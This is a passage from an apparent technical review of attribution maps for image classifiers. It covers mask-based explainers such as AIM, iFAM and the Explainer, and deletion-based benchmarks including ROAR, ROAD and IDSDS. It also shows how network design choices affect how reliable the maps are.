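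The main tests use birds on misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds consists of water birds and land birds cut out and pasted onto pictures of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of training pictures but only half of test pictures. TravelingBirds gives each of 200 species its own kind of background in training and shuffles the backgrounds for testing. Hard-ImageNet has 15 classes of objects, such as "balance beam" and "snorkel", that can often be identified from their surroundings.

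The table compares a ConvNeXt-tiny with two AIM versions of it. For Waterbirds, accuracy is that of the worst combination of bird and background. Localisation is the share of the network's Grad-CAM map that falls on the object. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | AIM, 25% kept | AIM, 35% kept | Localisation, ordinary | AIM, 25% kept | AIM, 35% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
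| Waterbirds, 100% match | 39.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 68.5 |
| Waterbirds, 95% match | 81.6 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 77.7 |
| Hard-ImageNet | 96.2 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 36.6 | 40.1 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

The gains in accuracy on the bird pictures are good evidence that AIM makes a network depend less on the background, because a network that relied on the background would fail when it changed. The localisation scores are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds with a 100% match, the version that keeps 25% of locations gained 34 points in accuracy but less than one in localisation. On Hard-ImageNet, the 35% version became more accurate while its localisation got worse. The localisation scores also come from Grad-CAM, so they do not test whether AIM's own masks show what the network uses.

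### Do these masks hide pixels?

Alshami and colleagues describe the relation between mask and decision as "what you see causes what you get". This is true of cells on the feature grid, but each cell's receptive field extends far beyond the pixels beneath it, as in the masked VGG. A mask that keeps only the cells over a bird may therefore also keep information about the surrounding water.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) measured this leak on Waterbirds with a vision transformer. It used the true outline of each bird as the mask, so errors in selecting pixels could not affect the result. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 97.2% with the input masked and 84.0% with the same masks applied to the late features instead. Each patch in a transformer can exchange information with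 every other patch from the first layer, so the leak may be smaller in a convolutional network.

Soft masks also leak information, because later layers can amplify a feature that a mask value of 0.01 has made faint. AIM avoids this by using only zeros and ones in its masks.

Aniraj and colleagues' own design, iFAM, uses such hard masks on the input. Its selector divides the image into a few object parts and a background. The predictor then processes only the patches in the parts. The network blocks all exchange of information with the other patches at every layer, so the predictor cannot use their values, however it is trained. iFAM reached 97.0% accuracy on the worst combination in Waterbirds, almost the same as with the true outlines.

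Masking the input does not stop iFAM's selector from encoding the class in the mask, because the selector still processes the whole image. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that a selector trained only to help classification can pass the class through the mask's shape. They therefore add training terms that encourage coherent parts with the same meaning across classes, which makes such encoding harder but does not rule it out.

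Encoding is also possible in AIM, because the small networks that choose its masks receive an average over the whole feature grid and train together with the classifier. When Baumhauer and colleagues gave their selector a similar summary of the whole image, it kept only a single cell. They interpreted this as a form of cheating and abandoned the idea. AIM's target of 25% or 35% discourages such an extreme mask, but a mask that meets the target can still take many shapes.

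### A separate explainer for a frozen classifier

To explain an existing classifier, researchers can train only the selector. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) train a network called the Explainer to produce one mask per class for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The Explainer is trained so that the classifier recognises the correct classes in the masked image and is as uncertain as possible about the part that the mask removes. Further terms in the loss keep the masks smooth and within a range of sizes.

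Because the classifier's weights are fixed, it cannot learn a code shared with the Explainer, such as a certain corner meaning "dog". The Explainer can still exploit shapes that the classifier already responds to, as the mask optimisers do.

Stalder and colleagues tested the Explainer's masks on VGG-16 with photographs that often contain several kinds of object. For pictures with a dog, the average probability of "dog" was 58.0% without a mask, 57.6% with the mask for "dog" and 5.9% with the mask for "cat". With Grad-CAM's masks for "dog" and "cat", it was 41.9% and 8.2%. The Explainer's masks therefore separate the classes well and keep what the classifier needs. Its masks for "train" also included the tracks, which showed that the classifier depends on context.

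But the classifier made its original decision from the whole image, without the mask. For pictures with a person, the mask for "person" raised the average probability from 69.4% to 71.0%, probably because it hid other objects that would have received some of the probability. As with the information bottleneck, the mask shows only what is sufficient for the class. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) adds statistical control by looking for the smallest set of features that preserves a prediction within a chosen error level. Here too, the control applies to the prediction from the reduced image.

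Stalder and colleagues also trained the Explainer on the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions, partly to get masks for objects that the classifier had missed. They consider this safe for classifiers that make few mistakes on the training images. When the classifier gets an image wrong, however, the Explainer's mask may show evidence for a class that the classifier did not choose.

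The masks can slightly lower the classifier's accuracy. Stalder and colleagues think this may be because the masks remove helpful background, and they suggest retraining the classifier on both original and masked images. Retraining would bring the classifier closer to what the masks show, but it would also let the classifier learn the masks' shapes, which would make encoding possible again.

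## How network design changes attribution quality

Networks such as BagNet and B-cos are designed to give better attribution maps than ordinary networks, but deletion scores cannot show whether they do. Images with deleted pixels are unlike any the network was trained on, and the scores also depend on how confident the network is.

### Unfamiliar images and confident networks

Deletion tests treat a fall in class probability as a sign that the removed pixels held evidence, but the probability can also fall because the network was never trained on images with pixels removed. To separate the two effects, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly was right on only 0.5% of the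 altered ones. New ResNet-50s trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the evidence, and the original network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a bad map look good. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, but with retraining it stayed level until they reached the informative ones.

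A more confident network can give the same map a worse deletion score, even when it relies on the same pixels. Suppose a network's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by 2 on the whole image, by 1 after one removal and by 0 after another. The probabilities of "dog" are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.5, and their average, the deletion score, is 0.70. If a second network doubles every class score but is otherwise identical, its probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.5, and the deletion score rises to 0.79.

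### Retraining and its side effects

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar images with remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which trains new networks on images that lack the highest-ranked pixels. The missing pixels are then no longer unfamiliar to the networks, and a larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map. Khakzar and colleagues later used ROAR to test pathway gradients.

On ImageNet and on sets of food and bird photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random order of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages a map over noisy copies of the image, did not help either. Squaring the values before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, gave maps that did far better than random, though Hooker and colleagues could not explain why.

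Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network may use different evidence from the original. But they argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a new network can learn to recognise. This form of encoding penalises a good map. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class from the masks alone, and concluded that such leakage had influenced many earlier evaluations. Its own variant of the removal test, ROAD, fills the holes with noisy estimates instead of one fixed colour.

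The shape of a map affects its score in both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps and repeated the tests. Blurring improved the mean result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. It might still make the existing information more usable, for example by cancelling positive and negative values of neighbouring pixels, so these figures alone do not prove the tests wrong.

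ROAR's scores are harder to defend when no attribution method is involved. On bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28.2% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle much higher, although neither choice of pixels depends on a network. In Khakzar and colleagues' retraining test, the smoothed pathway gradient came first on both datasets, and some of its lead may come from this bias toward removing contiguous regions.

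### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, test maps without cutting holes in the image or retraining the network. They change every pixel value by +1 or −1 on the 0 to 255 scale, too little for a person to notice, choosing the signs that should make the network misclassify the image. They then undo the changes in the order given by the map and record how quickly the original probability returns. They leave out images that the network still classifies correctly after the change.

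The study added two controls, a random order, which should rank last, and an edge detector, which should rank second to last. Both did so in all 15 combinations of five networks and three datasets. With ordinary deletion, the random order ranked last in only two combinations and the edge detector second to last in three. The ranking of methods was also more stable across combinations than with deletion, with an average rank correlation of 0.47 versus 0.24.

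SmoothGrad came first, with an average score of 0.562, followed by the plain gradient at 0.544. Integrated Gradients scored 0.488 and Grad-CAM 0.477. The mathematics of the test may explain this order. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's loss with respect to pixel i, and ε the size of the change. The signs follow the gradient, so the whole perturbation raises the loss by approximately

$$\sum_i \varepsilon\,|g_i|$$

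Undoing the change to pixel i lowers the loss by about ε|gᵢ|. The best order for undoing the changes is therefore close to a ranking by gradient size, which a plain gradient map gives. The test measures whether small changes alter the score and provides little evidence about what happens when a pixel is removed.

Nieradzik and colleagues also point out that restoring pixels raised the probability or left it level in 96.7% of steps, whereas deleting them lowered it or left it level in only 64.8%. But the approximation predicts this too, since every restored pixel lowers the loss a little.

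### Deleting one of 16 tiles

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove larger regions but make the network familiar with the holes first. Their measure, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), works as follows:

1. Divide each image into a 4×4 grid of tiles.
2. Fine-tune the network for 30 epochs, deleting one random tile from half of the training images.
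3. For a test image, delete each of the 16 tiles in turn and record how far the class score falls.
4. Add up the attributions inside each tile.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all test images.

In symbols, with $A_m(x_n)$ for the attribution sum in tile m of image n, and $x_n^{(m)}$ for that image without the tile,

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_m(x_n)\big\rangle_m,\; \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_m\Big)$$

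The rank correlation r is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if four tiles cause drops of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a map gives them scores of 4, 6, 1 and 0, only the top two are swapped, so r is 0.8.

Doubling every class score doubles the drops in score but does not change their order, so the network's confidence does not affect the result. The deleted tile is chosen at random during fine-tuning, so its position gives no information about the class. One fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate all attribution methods, whereas ROAR requires training new networks for each one.

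Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy that the network lost when images contained unfamiliar holes. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the tile whose removal did the most harm in each image, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After fine-tuning, it fell from 76.9% to 54.0%.

The map now explains the fine-tuned network instead of the original, but the two appear to be similar. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The ranking of methods hardly changed with the colour of the deleted tile or the random seed. With 64 smaller tiles, the ranking stayed similar, but most methods' scores fell between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

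### Results for 23 methods

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods, including two designed for vision transformers and the built-in maps of B-cos and BagNet. The table shows a selection of these methods for an ordinary ResNet-50. It includes two older tests that do not fine-tune the network. One deletes tiles cumulatively, and the other deletes each tile separately. Higher is better in every column.

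| Method | Cumulative deletion | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.528 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.523 | 0.302 | 0.192 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient, without sign | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
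| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 |

The best general method scores only about 0.25. Grad-CAM clearly outperforms the other methods on both older tests, but it loses much of its advantage once the network has been trained on images with missing tiles. The results for Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline hardly change.

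SmoothGrad worsens every method it is combined with, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues and contradicts the ranking of Nieradzik and colleagues. The tests measure different things, since a map can show where tiny changes matter without showing the effect of removing a whole tile.

The sign of the attributions also matters. Discarding it lowers the best IDSDS from 0.255 to 0.125, but raises the same method's score on cumulative deletion from 0.198 to 0.273. Earlier studies had preferred unsigned maps based on such cumulative tests. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every deletion, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did better on cumulative deletion too. The researchers suggest that sign matters more when little of the image is missing, and that size matters more when most of it is gone.

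BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from patches of 33×33 pixels, scores 0.797 with its own map. The B-cos ResNet-50 has the second-highest score, 0.314, but this is only 0.06 above the best method on the ordinary ResNet-50. B-cos maps had a much larger lead in the Grid Pointing Game.

### Does single deletion favour BagNet?

The test suits BagNet almost by construction. BagNet's class score is an average over patches, so deleting tile m can change the score only through the patches that touch it:

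$$f(x) - f(x^{(m)}) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p\ \text{touching}\ m}\Big[w\cdot\varphi(x_p) - w\cdot\varphi\big(x^{(m)}_p\big)\Big]$$

If no patch crossed the edge of a tile, every affected patch would become completely blank. The second term would then have the same sum for every tile, so the drop would equal the tile's total on the map minus a constant. Subtracting a constant does not change a ranking, so the IDSDS would be exactly 1.

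In practice, some patches cross the tile edges. On a 224-pixel image, each tile is 56 pixels wide, so along one axis a 33-pixel patch has 24 positions wholly inside the tile and 64 that straddle an edge. This overlap is probably why BagNet scores 0.797 instead of 1.

Hesse and colleagues concede that single deletion assumes the network processes the tiles independently, which may not be true. They accept this as a simplification that every deletion test makes in some form. It is a problem for networks with redundant evidence, because a map that marks two dogs as important scores poorly if either dog alone is enough for the class.

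However, BagNet's advantage is more than an artefact. Any network could get an IDSDS of 1 from an occlusion map made with the same 16 tiles, because that map would list the drop from deleting each tile. The low scores on the ResNet-50 therefore mean that the tested methods predict those drops badly. But an occlusion map of a ResNet-50 may not predict what happens when several tiles are deleted together. In BagNet, the effects of distant tiles add up, so the same map predicts the effect of deleting one tile or several. IDSDS doesn't measure this because it deletes one tile at a time, and a test that deleted combinations of tiles might well put BagNet further ahead.

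### Depth, width, normalisation and biases

Because IDSDS allows comparisons between networks, Hesse and colleagues could change one part of a design at a time and see whether most attribution methods did better or worse:

| Change | Effect on IDSDS |
|---|---|
| More layers (ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152) | Falls |
| Wider layers (Wide ResNet-50) | Falls for almost all methods |
| No batch normalisation | Rises for all methods tested |
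| No biases either | Rises further for almost all methods |
| Maps of the probability instead of the class score | Falls for almost all methods |
| VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 | Rises |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) instead of ResNet-50 | Falls |

VGG networks showed the same pattern for depth, normalisation, biases and softmax. The gain from removing biases fits the theory, since gradient times input and Integrated Gradients agree without them. Removing only batch normalisation also helped, which was a new finding. Batch normalisation adds biases, so removing it may help partly for the same reason, though Hesse and colleagues leave open whether normalisation also does harm in other ways.

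IDSDS measures drops in the class score, but a softmax probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. A map of the probability therefore explains a different quantity from the one IDSDS measures, which makes the softmax result less surprising.

The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable from one network to another, but the best method changed. Grad-CAM and the closely related XGrad-CAM tended to do best on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline tended to do best on those with low scores. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the last layer is enough to explain a simple network, but that a complicated one requires a method that takes every layer into account. On the vision transformer, a version of LRP adapted to transformers tied for first with Integrated Gradients.

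These experiments compare one set of pretrained weights per design, so differences in training may account for some of the changes.

### What the restrictions cost in accuracy

Across the networks they tested, Hesse and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to have a lower best IDSDS. They describe this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the price varies enormously between restrictions, as the ImageNet accuracies show:

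| Network | Before fine-tuning | Difference from ResNet-50 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | – | 76.9% |
| Without batch normalisation | 75.8% | −0.3 | 75.1% |
| Without batch normalisation or biases | 73.5% | −2.6 | 73.3% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 75.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2% | −11.9 | 68.4% |

The B-cos network scores 0.06 higher on IDSDS than the best method on the ResNet-50, with almost no loss of accuracy. BagNet scores 0.54 higher, but its accuracy is 11.9 percentage points lower. Fine-tuning narrows that accuracy gap to 8.5 points, which suggests that BagNet's original training had left room for improvement. Removing batch normalisation also improves the maps and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points.

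ResNet-152 and the Wide ResNet-50 reach nearly the same accuracy (78.3% and 78.5%), but the extra depth lowers IDSDS more than the extra width does. A user who needs a more accurate ResNet and reliable maps would do better to widen the network than to deepen it.

Redundancy is one possible reason for the trade-off. Nieradzik (2025), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Microscopic Wood Identification*, found that more accurate networks tend to have more combinations of image regions that each preserve the classification. A single deletion reveals less about what a network uses when it has more of these combinations. The lower IDSDS of accurate networks may therefore come partly from the test and partly from the difficulty of describing such networks with one number per tile.

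### Retraining only the classification head

Attribution maps can change drastically even when the design and nearly all the weights stay the same. Gairola and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of trained networks and trained only a new linear head, once with the usual softmax loss and once with binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy penalises every wrong class that gets a high score, so the head has to rely on features that are specific to the correct class.

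The table gives results for networks that had originally learned from class labels. Apart from accuracy, the figures are localisation scores in the Grid Pointing Game, all in percent:

| | ResNet-50, softmax loss | ResNet-50, binary cross-entropy | B-cos ResNet-50, softmax loss | B-cos ResNet-50, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 |
| LRP | 9 | 32 | – | – |
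| B-cos map | – | – | 15 | 87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14 | 28 | 24 | 86 |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 18 | 15 | 65 |
| Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 | 14 | 72 |

When a B-cos network is trained with the softmax loss, its B-cos map localises worse than Integrated Gradients on the same network. Good localisation in B-cos networks therefore depends on the loss as well as the alignment of weights and inputs. B-cos networks are normally trained with binary cross-entropy and standard ResNets with softmax, so the loss could also explain part of the small B-cos lead in IDSDS.

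The effect also appeared in networks that had learned their features without class labels. LRP's localisation rose from 52% to 92% for a ResNet-50 trained with one such method, DINO, and from 19% to 51% for the image half of CLIP. However, gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on ordinary networks trained without labels.

More complex heads gave mixed results. Replacing the linear head on the DINO network with three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the localisation of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. Ordinary three-layer heads also raised accuracy on ImageNet, but often made localisation worse.

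None of this shows that the maps became more consistent. When Gairola and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, training ordinary ResNet-50s with binary cross-entropy reliably made their predictions more stable only when LRP ranked the pixels. Results with the other methods were mixed. As with the two equivalent heads, each map may be right about its own head, and a scattered map may be correct for a head that uses features shared by many classes.

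### Similar performance, different maps

Networks that perform equally well can have very different attribution maps. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures would seem to people. They froze the convolutional layers and trained ten heads for each network, varying the random starting weights and the data split.

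Within one network, the Grad-CAM maps from different heads agreed closely. Their average correlation was 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. This is partly because all ten heads used the same frozen feature maps. Maps from different networks generally agreed weakly, even where the networks' predictions were about equally good.

Some of the disagreement between maps reflects differences in what the networks had learned. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated, so a network could predict one by measuring the other. Once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no relation to authenticity, while those of the other four were still weakly related to it. The VGG maps also differed most from the other maps, which could still accurately show what their own networks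 used.

One set of maps was made by covering small squares of the image and recording the change in the prediction. The average correlation between different networks' maps was near zero, except between the two VGGs, where it was 0.35. These maps measure effects on the output directly, so the low correlations suggest that the networks relied on different pixels. But the maps are also very fine-grained, which lowers any correlation, and for some images the correlation was above 0.5. The networks predicted a rating rather than a class, so ordinary classifiers may disagree more or less than these did.

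The choice of attribution method can affect a map as much as the choice of network. Nieradzik and colleagues compared maps that different methods produced for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and found an average correlation of 0.48 on a ResNet-50 but only 0.22 on a ConvNeXt-tiny.
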